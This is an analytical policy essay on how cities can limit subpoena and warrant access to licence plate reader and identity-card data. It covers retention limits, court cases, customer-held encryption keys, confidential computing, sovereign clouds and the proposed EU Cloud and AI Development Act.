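Repeated demands weaken a short retention limit. Suppose an immigration agent wants to follow the car for the coming month. If the city keeps reads for 30 days, the agent can wait and serve one subpoena for all 180 sightings. Under a 48-hour limit, the agent needs 15 subpoenas, one every two days, each yielding 12 sightings. This takes more work and gives the city 15 chances to object, but it produces the same record. Under a three-minute limit, the agent would need 480 demands a day.

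Quick deletion protects past sightings much better than future ones. The agent can serve repeated subpoenas on the city that keeps data for 48 hours, but none will recover a sighting from more than two days before the first subpoena. This helps someone who becomes a target after visiting a clinic or a demonstration, but does little for someone the agent is already following.

A court could order the city with the 48-hour limit to stop deleting, which would be simpler than repeated subpoenas. After 28 days, the city would hold 6 million reads, as many as if it had chosen a 30-day limit.

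### Recording fewer details

A city can also avoid collecting the most sensitive detail, so that nobody can subpoena it from the city. New York City issues a municipal identity card, IDNYC, to residents regardless of their immigration status, and IDNYC's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the city will not ask applicants about that status.

The records a city still keeps may be enough to identify people. ICE subpoenaed the names of everyone living in a Bronx migrant shelter that sleeps more than 2,000. On 6 November 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the city to provide some of the names, with birth dates and any other records that would help ICE identify the residents (Higgins, 2026, *Federal judge rules Mamdani administration must give ICE names of Bronx shelter*). The order covers only residents with "serious criminal histories", meaning people charged with any of eight crimes, from murder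 to grand larceny (Sundaram, 2026, *ICE subpoena puts a spotlight on the last emergency migrant shelter*).

ICE can use a name and birth date to search for a person in federal immigration files, so leaving out immigration status mainly protects people who are not in those files. The city argued that compiling the information would require an unduly broad and burdensome investigation, but Kaplan found that it had not shown this. An order can thus require a custodian to compile a new list from existing records.

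New Hampshire requires that plate readers be incapable of photographing the people in a car, so nobody can later run face recognition on the pictures.

### Keeping only the matches

Police can check plates against a hot list without building an archive if the system discards every read that does not match. The New Hampshire General Court requires this in its law *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*. Police may not record reads or send them anywhere, and must destroy them beyond recovery within three minutes. They may keep a read if the alert led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast, but only until the court case ends.

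An authority could still demand the retained matches, the log of inquiries, and the yearly totals of matches, stops, searches and arrests that each agency reports to the state. Control of the hot list also becomes more important, because whoever can add a plate will learn of future sightings. New Hampshire limits the list to certain purposes, which do not include civil immigration enforcement. But one of them is finding cars registered to anyone with "an outstanding warrant", and the provision does not require a judge's warrant, so an immigration officer could argue that a civil immigration warrant qualifies.

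New Hampshire's law covers less than its reputation suggests. *Number Plate Scanning Device* (New Hampshire General Court, 2016) defines the device as one mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer. Fixed cameras like the example city's do not meet that definition, so New Hampshire's experience is weak evidence about them.

The whole scheme was due to expire on 1 January 2027. A bill to cancel the expiry, described in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1059 (2026) Detail* (2026), cleared its House committee 15–0 and its Senate committee 5–0. The governor signed it on 28 May, according to the legislature's page on *HB1059* (2026).

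### Pointers and totals

A shared system can hold a pointer to a record instead of the record itself. *State of Illinois v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) explains that the commercial drivers' database at the centre of the lawsuit works this way. The central site forwards queries to the state that has the full file, and only the states hold the details of how each driver qualified for a licence.

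If the association that runs the database had handed over all 17 million pointers, the federal government would still have had to get the full files from the states. But the pointers include Social Security numbers and birth dates, which make it easy to find the same people in other databases. A pointer with only a licence number and a state would have been less useful to immigration officers.

The design works poorly for location data. If several cities built a joint index showing only which of them had recorded a given plate, an entry linking a car to Tacoma would by itself reveal that the car had been there.

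Aggregation, which means keeping totals instead of individual records, removes more information. If the example city needs its cameras only to plan roads, it can store an hourly count for each one. It would then hold 1,200 numbers a day instead of 200,000 reads, and an authority that obtained them would learn how busy the roads were. This works only if the city destroys the reads behind the counts and the counts are not too small. If a camera on a lane with one house counts a single car at 3 a.m., that car can be identified without its plate number.

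### New York's identity-card files

New York City tried to combine several of these methods. When it created IDNYC in 2014, it required applicants to prove who they were and where they lived, and it scanned their passports, licences and bills. The law let the city keep the scans for two years. By the end of 2016, the agency in charge had to decide whether it still needed them. Unless it decided that it did, the city had to destroy them by 31 December.

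Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Mayor Bill de Blasio said he would purge the documents rather than hand them to the federal government, according to DNAinfo (2016), a local news site. Two Republican members of the state assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, requested the scans under the state's freedom of information law. On 5 December they sued to stop the city from destroying them, and a Staten Island judge, Philip Minardo, ordered it to keep everything while he considered the case. Two days later the agency decided it no longer needed the scans.

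Police witnesses in *Matter of Castorina v de Blasio* (Minardo, 2017) disagreed about whether the city should keep the documents. John Miller, a deputy police commissioner, testified that his department had wanted the city to keep every document but had compromised on two years. By the deadline the department saw no security reason to keep them, and he thought storing them was the greater risk because hackers could break into any network. Edward Mullins, who led the sergeants' union, replied that an old address or a relative's name on a birth certificate could help detectives find a suspect.

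Minardo dismissed the suit on 3 April 2017. He held that the freedom of information law gives people a right to request records that an agency has, but does not oblige the agency to keep them. He also held that the lawmakers had no standing to challenge the deletion policy, because it had not injured them. Newsday reported that the destruction remained on hold until at least 17 April.

The lawmakers also challenged the refusal to release the scans with personal details removed. Bannon (2019) rejected that claim too in *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin*. Redacting 886,491 documents would have taken more than 66,000 hours and produced almost 2 million nearly blank pages. The city had already supplied a table of totals by document type, which was as informative as those pages would have been. Her ruling treated the scans as still available, which suggests that the litigation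 had delayed their deletion well past the scheduled date.

The table includes 376,692 machine-readable foreign passports, so the scans would have given immigration officers a ready-made list of New Yorkers who were probably not citizens, including people the federal government had never encountered.

Deleting the scans would have left other personal data in the city's files. Newsday quoted the city's commissioner of immigrant affairs, Nisha Agarwal, as testifying in January 2017, "We are keeping name, address, signature, photo." An authority with a court order could still have found out where a cardholder lived. The city also searches the photographs, comparing each new applicant's picture with those of earlier applicants to catch people applying twice. Software flagged seven cases in the first quarter of 2026, according to the New York City Human Resources Administration's *New York City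 Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2026). By then the programme had more than 1.9 million cardholders.

Disclosures appear to be rare. The New York City Human Resources Administration's *New York City Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2025) shows that the agency gave law enforcement information about one applicant, under a subpoena, in the second quarter of 2025. The agency gave law enforcement no applicant information in the first quarter of 2026.

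The rules have since loosened slightly. The New York City Human Resources Administration's *Notice of Adoption of Amendments to Chapter 6 of Title 68* (2025) deleted a promise not to copy or scan applicants' documents. The change took effect on 10 August 2025, according to the agency's *IDNYC Expansion of Eligible Documents* (2025). The underlying law, *New York city identity card* in the New York City Administrative Code, still forbids the city to keep copies longer than it needs to review the application. An agency seeking copies could therefore obtain them only during that review, unless another law required the city to preserve them.

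### Duties to keep evidence

The Supreme Court has accepted that routine deletion is legitimate, even when secrecy is part of its purpose. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), a case about an accounting firm that shredded documents on the energy company Enron, the Court observed that businesses commonly adopt deletion policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell their staff to follow a valid policy.

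A custodian must keep relevant material once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or receives a subpoena, even if the subpoena gives it weeks to respond and no judge has yet enforced the demand. In a federal civil case, a judge can order measures to make up for lost electronic data. The harshest sanctions, such as telling a jury to assume that the data was unfavourable, require proof that the custodian meant to deprive the other side of it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not formally begun.

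The reason for a deletion and its timing therefore both matter. De Blasio's remark gave the lawmakers an argument about motive, but the council had set the deletion date two years before the election. A city that adopted a 48-hour limit the day after an immigration officer called about a particular car would be in a much weaker position.

A duty to preserve some records does not have to suspend the whole deletion schedule. A subpoena for one car should require the city with the 48-hour schedule to save that car's 12 sightings and let it keep deleting the rest, if its software can separate them. If it cannot, the city may have to stop deleting altogether, much as OpenAI had to keep most consumers' deleted chats because of a copyright case.

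Record-keeping laws also limit how soon agencies can delete data. New York City's charter forbids an agency to destroy records without approval from the records commissioner, the city's chief lawyer and the head of the agency concerned. New York State law also prohibits destroying a document that someone has requested under the freedom of information law. A single request from a journalist can therefore preserve records for months, though nobody could file one in time to save a plate read that is deleted after three minutes. State law may also set a minimum retention period. If police in Alabama must keep plate data for five years, a city council there cannot require them to delete it after 48 hours.

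### Audit logs and leftover results

Short retention conflicts with auditing because auditors need a log of searches that is kept longer than the license plate reads themselves. New Hampshire requires agencies to record every inquiry and keep those records the same way they keep their criminal history logs. S.T.O.P., which wants a 48-hour limit in New York, also wants police to document every search, which would create a similar record.

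Suppose the example city's officers run 100 searches a day. If the city kept its search log for two years, as Washington's law requires, the log would hold 73,000 entries, far fewer than the reads the cameras make in a day. But every entry concerns a car that interested the police, and a subpoena for the log might reveal an investigation, a witness or an abuse victim. The New Hampshire Department of Safety's *Automated License Plate Reader Registration Rules* (2018) also make it easy to know whom to send a demand to, because they require each agency to name a custodian for its audit records.

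I think plate numbers should stay in the log, because misuse by officers is a proven problem and the log reveals far less than the reads. If the city recorded only the officer, time and case number, an officer who searched for an ex-wife's car under a real case number would be even harder to catch. The city can reduce the exposure by not logging results, and by deleting each entry once an auditor has checked it and any complaint period has passed.

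Results can also survive in other files. If a detective copies "seen outside the clinic at 14:10" into a case report, that information remains after the picture is deleted. The same problem would arise if a chatbot company erased a conversation but kept a profile drawn from it. New York's council anticipated this in its identity-card law, which forbids the city to note on the application form which kind of document an applicant used. Such a note would have preserved the most revealing fact, that the applicant used a foreign passport, after the city deleted the scan.

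### The cost to investigations

Deletion has little effect on hot-list alerts, which happen as the car passes. The Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024), a guide to regulating the technology, lists these alerts among the main police uses. But deletion does limit searches of past reads. If a burglar breaks into a shop on Friday evening and the owner discovers it on Monday morning, a 48-hour limit has already erased that night's reads, while a seven-day limit gives detectives until the following Friday to save them. Some crimes are discovered much later, and police may identify a murder suspect only weeks after the killing.

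Early deletion can also hurt suspects, who may need a license plate read to show that their car was somewhere else. They would have little recourse if the read had been deleted, because the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate due process only if they acted in bad faith.

To choose between seven days and 30, a council would need to know how old reads usually are when they help solve a case. There seems to be no published count. New Hampshire's yearly reports cover matches and arrests, but from a system that keeps almost nothing. Flock's figure of a million investigations aided does not show how old the reads were. Flock now offers a seven-day period, which suggests that it expects some departments to manage with a week but does not show that they can.

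A department that already keeps search logs could check how old its plate reads were when they proved useful. For each read that became evidence, it would compare the date of the read with the date of the search that found it. If almost all of these reads were less than a week old, keeping reads for 30 days instead of seven would expose 4.6 million more of them to subpoena and help police very little.

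## Keeping data and encryption keys under local control

A city that needs a week of license plate reads still holds 1.4 million records that someone could demand, but it can influence who receives the demand and whether the recipient can comply. Companies often sell this kind of control as "data residency" or "digital sovereignty", terms that don't distinguish between where the data is stored, who operates the system and who can read the data. Baker Donelson's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, a law firm's guide for customers, treats location as only one layer of control, alongside others such as staff access and encryption keys.

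### Location, operation and readability

The location of data matters mainly for ordinary search warrants, which have no force of their own across a border. Moving the servers makes little difference to a subpoena or a CLOUD Act order if the same company still controls the data. Moving them abroad can also add a risk. If they are in Germany, for example, German police can search the building.

The choice of operator determines whom an authority can serve, and therefore which courts can enforce the demand.

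A company that stores encrypted files but does not have the key can comply fully with an order to produce them and still hand over nothing readable.

### Four set-ups for one city

Suppose an immigration officer issues an administrative subpoena for one car's movements over the past week, and the example city's cameras have recorded that car 42 times.

| Set-up | Who receives the subpoena | Would the city know? | What the city could argue | What the officer would get |
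|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's shared cloud | The vendor | Only if the vendor tells it | The usual objections, if it reaches a court before the vendor complies | All 42 sightings |
| Vendor's cloud with customer-held keys | The vendor, then the city | Yes, once the officer needs readable data | Irrelevance, overbreadth, burden, commandeering | Encrypted files from the vendor; the sightings from the city if a court enforces the subpoena |
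| City's own servers | The city | Yes | The same | The sightings, if a court enforces the subpoena |
| Recognition on the camera, with only hot-list alerts sent on | The city | Yes | The same, and that it has no such records | Nothing, unless the car was on the hot list |

A city that runs its own servers can still be compelled to hand over its data. Delaware's labor department held its wage reports itself and had to turn them over, because courts apply the same test for enforcing a subpoena wherever the custodian keeps its files. But local control gives the city the chance to object. It sees every demand, can raise the Tenth Amendment, which a vendor cannot, and can wait for a judge's order, which took a year in Delaware.

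The benefit disappears if the vendor keeps a remote maintenance account on the city's servers, since the officer could argue that the vendor can still retrieve the reads. The city should open such an account only for a particular repair. It must also not connect the servers to a shared search network. Local storage does not stop the city's own detectives from running a search as a favour.

Recognition on the camera protects past movements best, because each camera discards a read as soon as it finds no match. But a vendor that can update the cameras remotely could set them to record, and courts have not settled whether they could order it to do so. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI open a dead gunman's iPhone. Two weeks later a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case. Investigators got into both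 phones by other means, so no higher court decided the question.

### How customer-held keys work

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. Cloud companies encrypt most of what they store but normally hold the keys as well. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but the company can still decrypt it to comply with a subpoena.

With customer-held keys, the cloud service creates a key for each file and encrypts that key with a master key. The city keeps the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device in its own building. When a detective opens a file, the service sends the encrypted file key to the module. The module decrypts the key and returns it, and the service uses it to decrypt the file. If the city switches off the module, the service can no longer open stored files.

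Encryption products with similar names differ in where they keep the key. In many "customer-managed" products, the master key stays in the provider's data centre and the customer only sets the rules for its use. Microsoft's External Key Management, which Baker Donelson describes, lets customers keep keys on their own hardware security modules. The strictest approach is to encrypt each file before it leaves the city, so that the provider never has the key or a readable copy.

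These differences could decide a court case. Under external key management, the provider's software briefly handles the file key and the readable file whenever someone opens the file, so a prosecutor could argue that the provider has the practical ability to get the data. But the city's module logs each request, and the city can set it to refuse unusual ones, so the provider could hardly collect a week of reads in secret. If the city encrypts files before sending them, the provider can hand over only scrambled data, file sizes, upload times and account details.

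Holding the encryption keys does not protect a city from a demand served on the city itself. The officer would ask for the reads rather than the key, and the city would have to decrypt them to comply. People sometimes refuse to reveal a password by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but organisations do not have that right.

Customer-held keys also make deletion more reliable, because destroying the master key makes every copy unreadable, including any backup the vendor has forgotten. But a city that accidentally loses its key can no longer read its evidence. A duty to preserve the data would also cover the key.

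### Why AI is harder to protect than storage

A company can store an encrypted file without decrypting it, but a model usually needs readable input. A plate-reading model, for example, puts the brightness of every pixel through many rounds of multiplication and addition, then outputs the most likely characters. Encryption makes the pixels look like random noise, so the same arithmetic produces a meaningless answer. Chatbots have the same problem with encrypted prompts. Whoever runs the model therefore normally has a readable copy of the input for at least a moment, even if someone else holds the keys to the stored files.

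Once a camera has turned the picture into text, it can replace each plate with a code computed from the plate and a secret key, so that the same plate always gives the same code. The vendor can store and match the codes without learning the plates. The key is essential because plates with three letters and four digits have only 26³ × 10⁴ combinations, about 176 million. Without a key, anyone could compute every code on an ordinary computer and look up the plates. Even with a key, the stored codes still record each car's movements. An agent who knows that a suspect drove past one camera at 8:02 on Monday and another at 17:40 on Tuesday may be able to identify the suspect's code and use it to track the car.

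Fully homomorphic encryption avoids the problem in principle because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that is correct once decrypted. But it adds so much computing work that it suits small calculations much better than large models.

Confidential computing is the more practical method. It lets a vendor's machines process readable data that the vendor's staff cannot see:

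1. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts everything there, decrypting it only inside the chip.
2. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program loaded in the sealed area.
3. The city's key module checks the signature and compares the program with the version the city has approved. It releases the key only if they match.
4. The program decrypts the images, reads the plates and encrypts the results with a key the city holds.

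If a court ordered the vendor to alter the program so that it copied the plates, the statement would change, the module would withhold the key, and the city would notice.

The method still depends on trust in the chip's maker, usually an American company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, and on the approved program not leaking data. In 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used home-made equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from sealed areas in recent server chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a cloud operator always has. A court is unlikely to order a company to attack its own machines, but the company can no longer say that it has no way to get the data.

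### What sovereign clouds change

American companies now sell European customers "sovereign" services that combine some of these measures. The term has no legal definition, as Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026) points out, so the details of each product matter more than its name.

Microsoft offers three kinds of sovereign cloud. In the Sovereign Public Cloud, Data Guardian allows remote access only by Microsoft staff who live in Europe. This reduces the risk that an engineer in the United States will retrieve data, but Microsoft still controls its European business, so a CLOUD Act order could cover the data. Encryption keys held outside Microsoft's cloud give better protection. The Sovereign Private Cloud moves some services into the customer's own data centre, so the legal position is similar to that of a city with its own servers. In the National Partner Clouds,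 European companies run Microsoft's software in France and Germany. An order to Microsoft would cover only what Microsoft could still obtain, for instance through technical support.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, starting in the German state of Brandenburg. It runs the service separately from its other regions, through German companies and with staff resident in the EU. Amazon still owns those companies, so it is as exposed to American orders as Microsoft is. Its stronger defence is its server design, which it says gives employees no way to read customers' data during processing. For a customer worried about American orders, whether that claim holds and who has the encryption keys matter more than where the data centre is.

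France applies a stricter standard to sensitive public-sector data. Its SecNumCloud certificate requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU, to store and administer data there, and to be immune to foreign authorities' requests. Orrick notes that American companies can still supply products to French public bodies through joint ventures with local firms. The Canadian order to OVHcloud showed that European ownership does not fully protect data.

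Baker Donelson reports that some analysts see "sovereignty-washing" in this market, where providers add local controls to a global system without removing the legal exposure. The firm advises customers to distrust assurances that the provider can change by itself and to prefer technical controls that an outsider can audit.

### Europe's proposed grading system

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would require most public bodies in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of four "assurance levels". The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions. The shares of public contracts below are Commission estimates that Propp reports.

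| Level | Main conditions | Who checks first | Could an American-owned provider qualify? | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; customer data stays there | The provider, then usually a national authority | Probably, through a European subsidiary | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff and support also in the EU; foreign-owned providers must prevent foreign access to data | An independent auditor | Possibly | About 20% |
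| 3 | No control from outside the EU; staff are EU citizens | An independent auditor | Only if the Commission recognises the United States | Under 10% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the software either; highest security certificate | An independent auditor | No | About 1% |

Governments would assess which activities help preserve public order and assign those to level 2, 3 or 4. Policing is one of the areas to be assessed, so a Belgian police force's plate readers would probably need at least level 2. A low-emission zone might need only level 1. A subsidiary that sent the zone's plate reads to New York under an American warrant would break the level 1 rule that data stays in the EU, but it would not have had to prove beforehand that it could refuse the warrant.

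Level 2 goes further by requiring a foreign-owned provider to show that it has taken "legal, technical and organisational measures" to prevent access by another country. A promise to resist would be poor evidence from a company that American courts can hold in contempt. Customer-held keys or confidential computing would be much better evidence, but the criteria do not require either. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critical report from a European think tank, warns that level 2 would still leave room for American companies' sovereign clouds. How much protection level 2 offers will depend on what evidence auditors accept.

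Levels 2 to 4 also forbid using data generated by the service to train AI systems that non-EU companies operate. Open Future objects that the ban does not explicitly cover all customer data or a provider's own training within the EU. For a city, the images it uploads may matter more than records of how its staff used the service.

The level 3 exception is open to countries that meet six conditions. One is an adequacy decision, which the United States already has for some companies. Another is that the country has no power to make providers cut off service, which Propp thinks could exclude the United States. European officials worry about such a "kill switch" because American sanctions in 2025 cut off International Criminal Court staff from American payment and shopping services.

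Public bodies could depart from the rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. These exceptions may be broad. In 2023 France's data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the national health data store, although France has since decided to move it to a French provider.

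The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal when updated on 18 November. Members of the European Parliament said in November that it should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Governments would have a year after the act took effect to finish their first assessments, and public bodies would then have up to 12 months to move to another service.

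### Cost, security and protectionism

Storage for a local system costs little compared with the staff who install updates, check backups and answer calls at night. If each of the example city's reads took up 200 kilobytes, a day's reads would fill 40 gigabytes and a 21-day archive about 840 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Moving an existing system also costs money. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, let the cloud proposal go ahead but asked for migration costs to be included in the main summary of costs and benefits. Uncertainty could add to the expense, and lawyers at Covington expect that some public bodies may put off moving to the cloud until governments settle which level they need (Inside Global Tech, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth*, 2026).

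Security is the best argument against local servers. A large cloud company can afford specialists whom a small city cannot, and keeping data out of reach of a subpoena does not protect it from criminals. Ransomware attacks crippled city systems in Atlanta in 2018 and Baltimore in 2019. Germany's federal information security office, quoted by Orrick, says that relying only on local cloud services is often "simply not possible". The security argument is much weaker against customer-held keys, which let a city use a large provider's defences without letting the provider read stored files. A city that can afford only one measure would usually do better to hold its own keys than to run its own servers.

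The dispute over protectionism mostly concerns levels 3 and 4, where ownership can disqualify a company however well it protects data. An earlier draft of the EU's cloud security certificate had a similar rule. *Building Resilience?*, a study by the think tank ECIPE, described it as limiting the highest grade to providers with global headquarters in the EU. The EU has still not adopted the certificate. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) argues against the new proposal on behalf of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. Propp notes, in the critics' favour, that foreign companies can qualify for the highest security level of the American government's own cloud programme.

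European companies have the opposite interest. OVHcloud has estimated that it can reach a competitive size only if 15 percent of Europe's public-sector purchasing is closed to foreign competitors. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, welcomes the act and its use of public demand to support European providers. Under the proposal, public bodies would also have to give some credit for European technology when they compare bids, though Covington's lawyers read the proposal as suggesting a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

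If compelled access is the only concern, an ownership rule is poorly targeted. It excludes an American provider that cannot read the data but admits a European one that can read it and does business in the United States. The rule is easier to justify as protection against a sudden loss of service, because controlling the encryption keys does not keep a foreign company's servers running.

### Contract terms that help

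A city that cannot afford new technology can still improve its contract. Baker Donelson warns that statements in press releases and sales material create no enforceable duties, so the city needs the terms written into the contract, along with a ban on the vendor changing them without the city's consent.

The duty to give notice should cover informal requests as well as legal orders. It should also bind subcontractors, because many vendors rent their servers from a larger cloud company, which an officer could serve with an order instead. If a judge orders secrecy, the contract can require the vendor to ask permission to tell the city's lawyers, and to tell the city as soon as the secrecy ends.

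If a contract requires the vendor to contest "overbroad" demands, the vendor decides what counts as overbroad. A better clause lists specific triggers, such as a demand that no judge has signed or one that identifies no target, and requires the vendor to refer the officer to the city and wait. A vendor can lawfully do this when it receives an administrative subpoena. It cannot safely ignore a grand jury subpoena, so the contract should require a prompt motion to quash. For a warrant, the contract can require little more than notice and a check that the vendor hands over only what the warrant covers.

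Limits on staff access make the contract's other terms more credible. The contract can bar the vendor's employees from opening the city's data unless the city has approved a specific support request for a fixed time and receives a log of the access. This limit may also help in courts that define control as a legal right to the data, because the vendor could argue that it has no such right. In courts that consider only whether the vendor is practically able to get the data, the contract also needs technical controls that block access.
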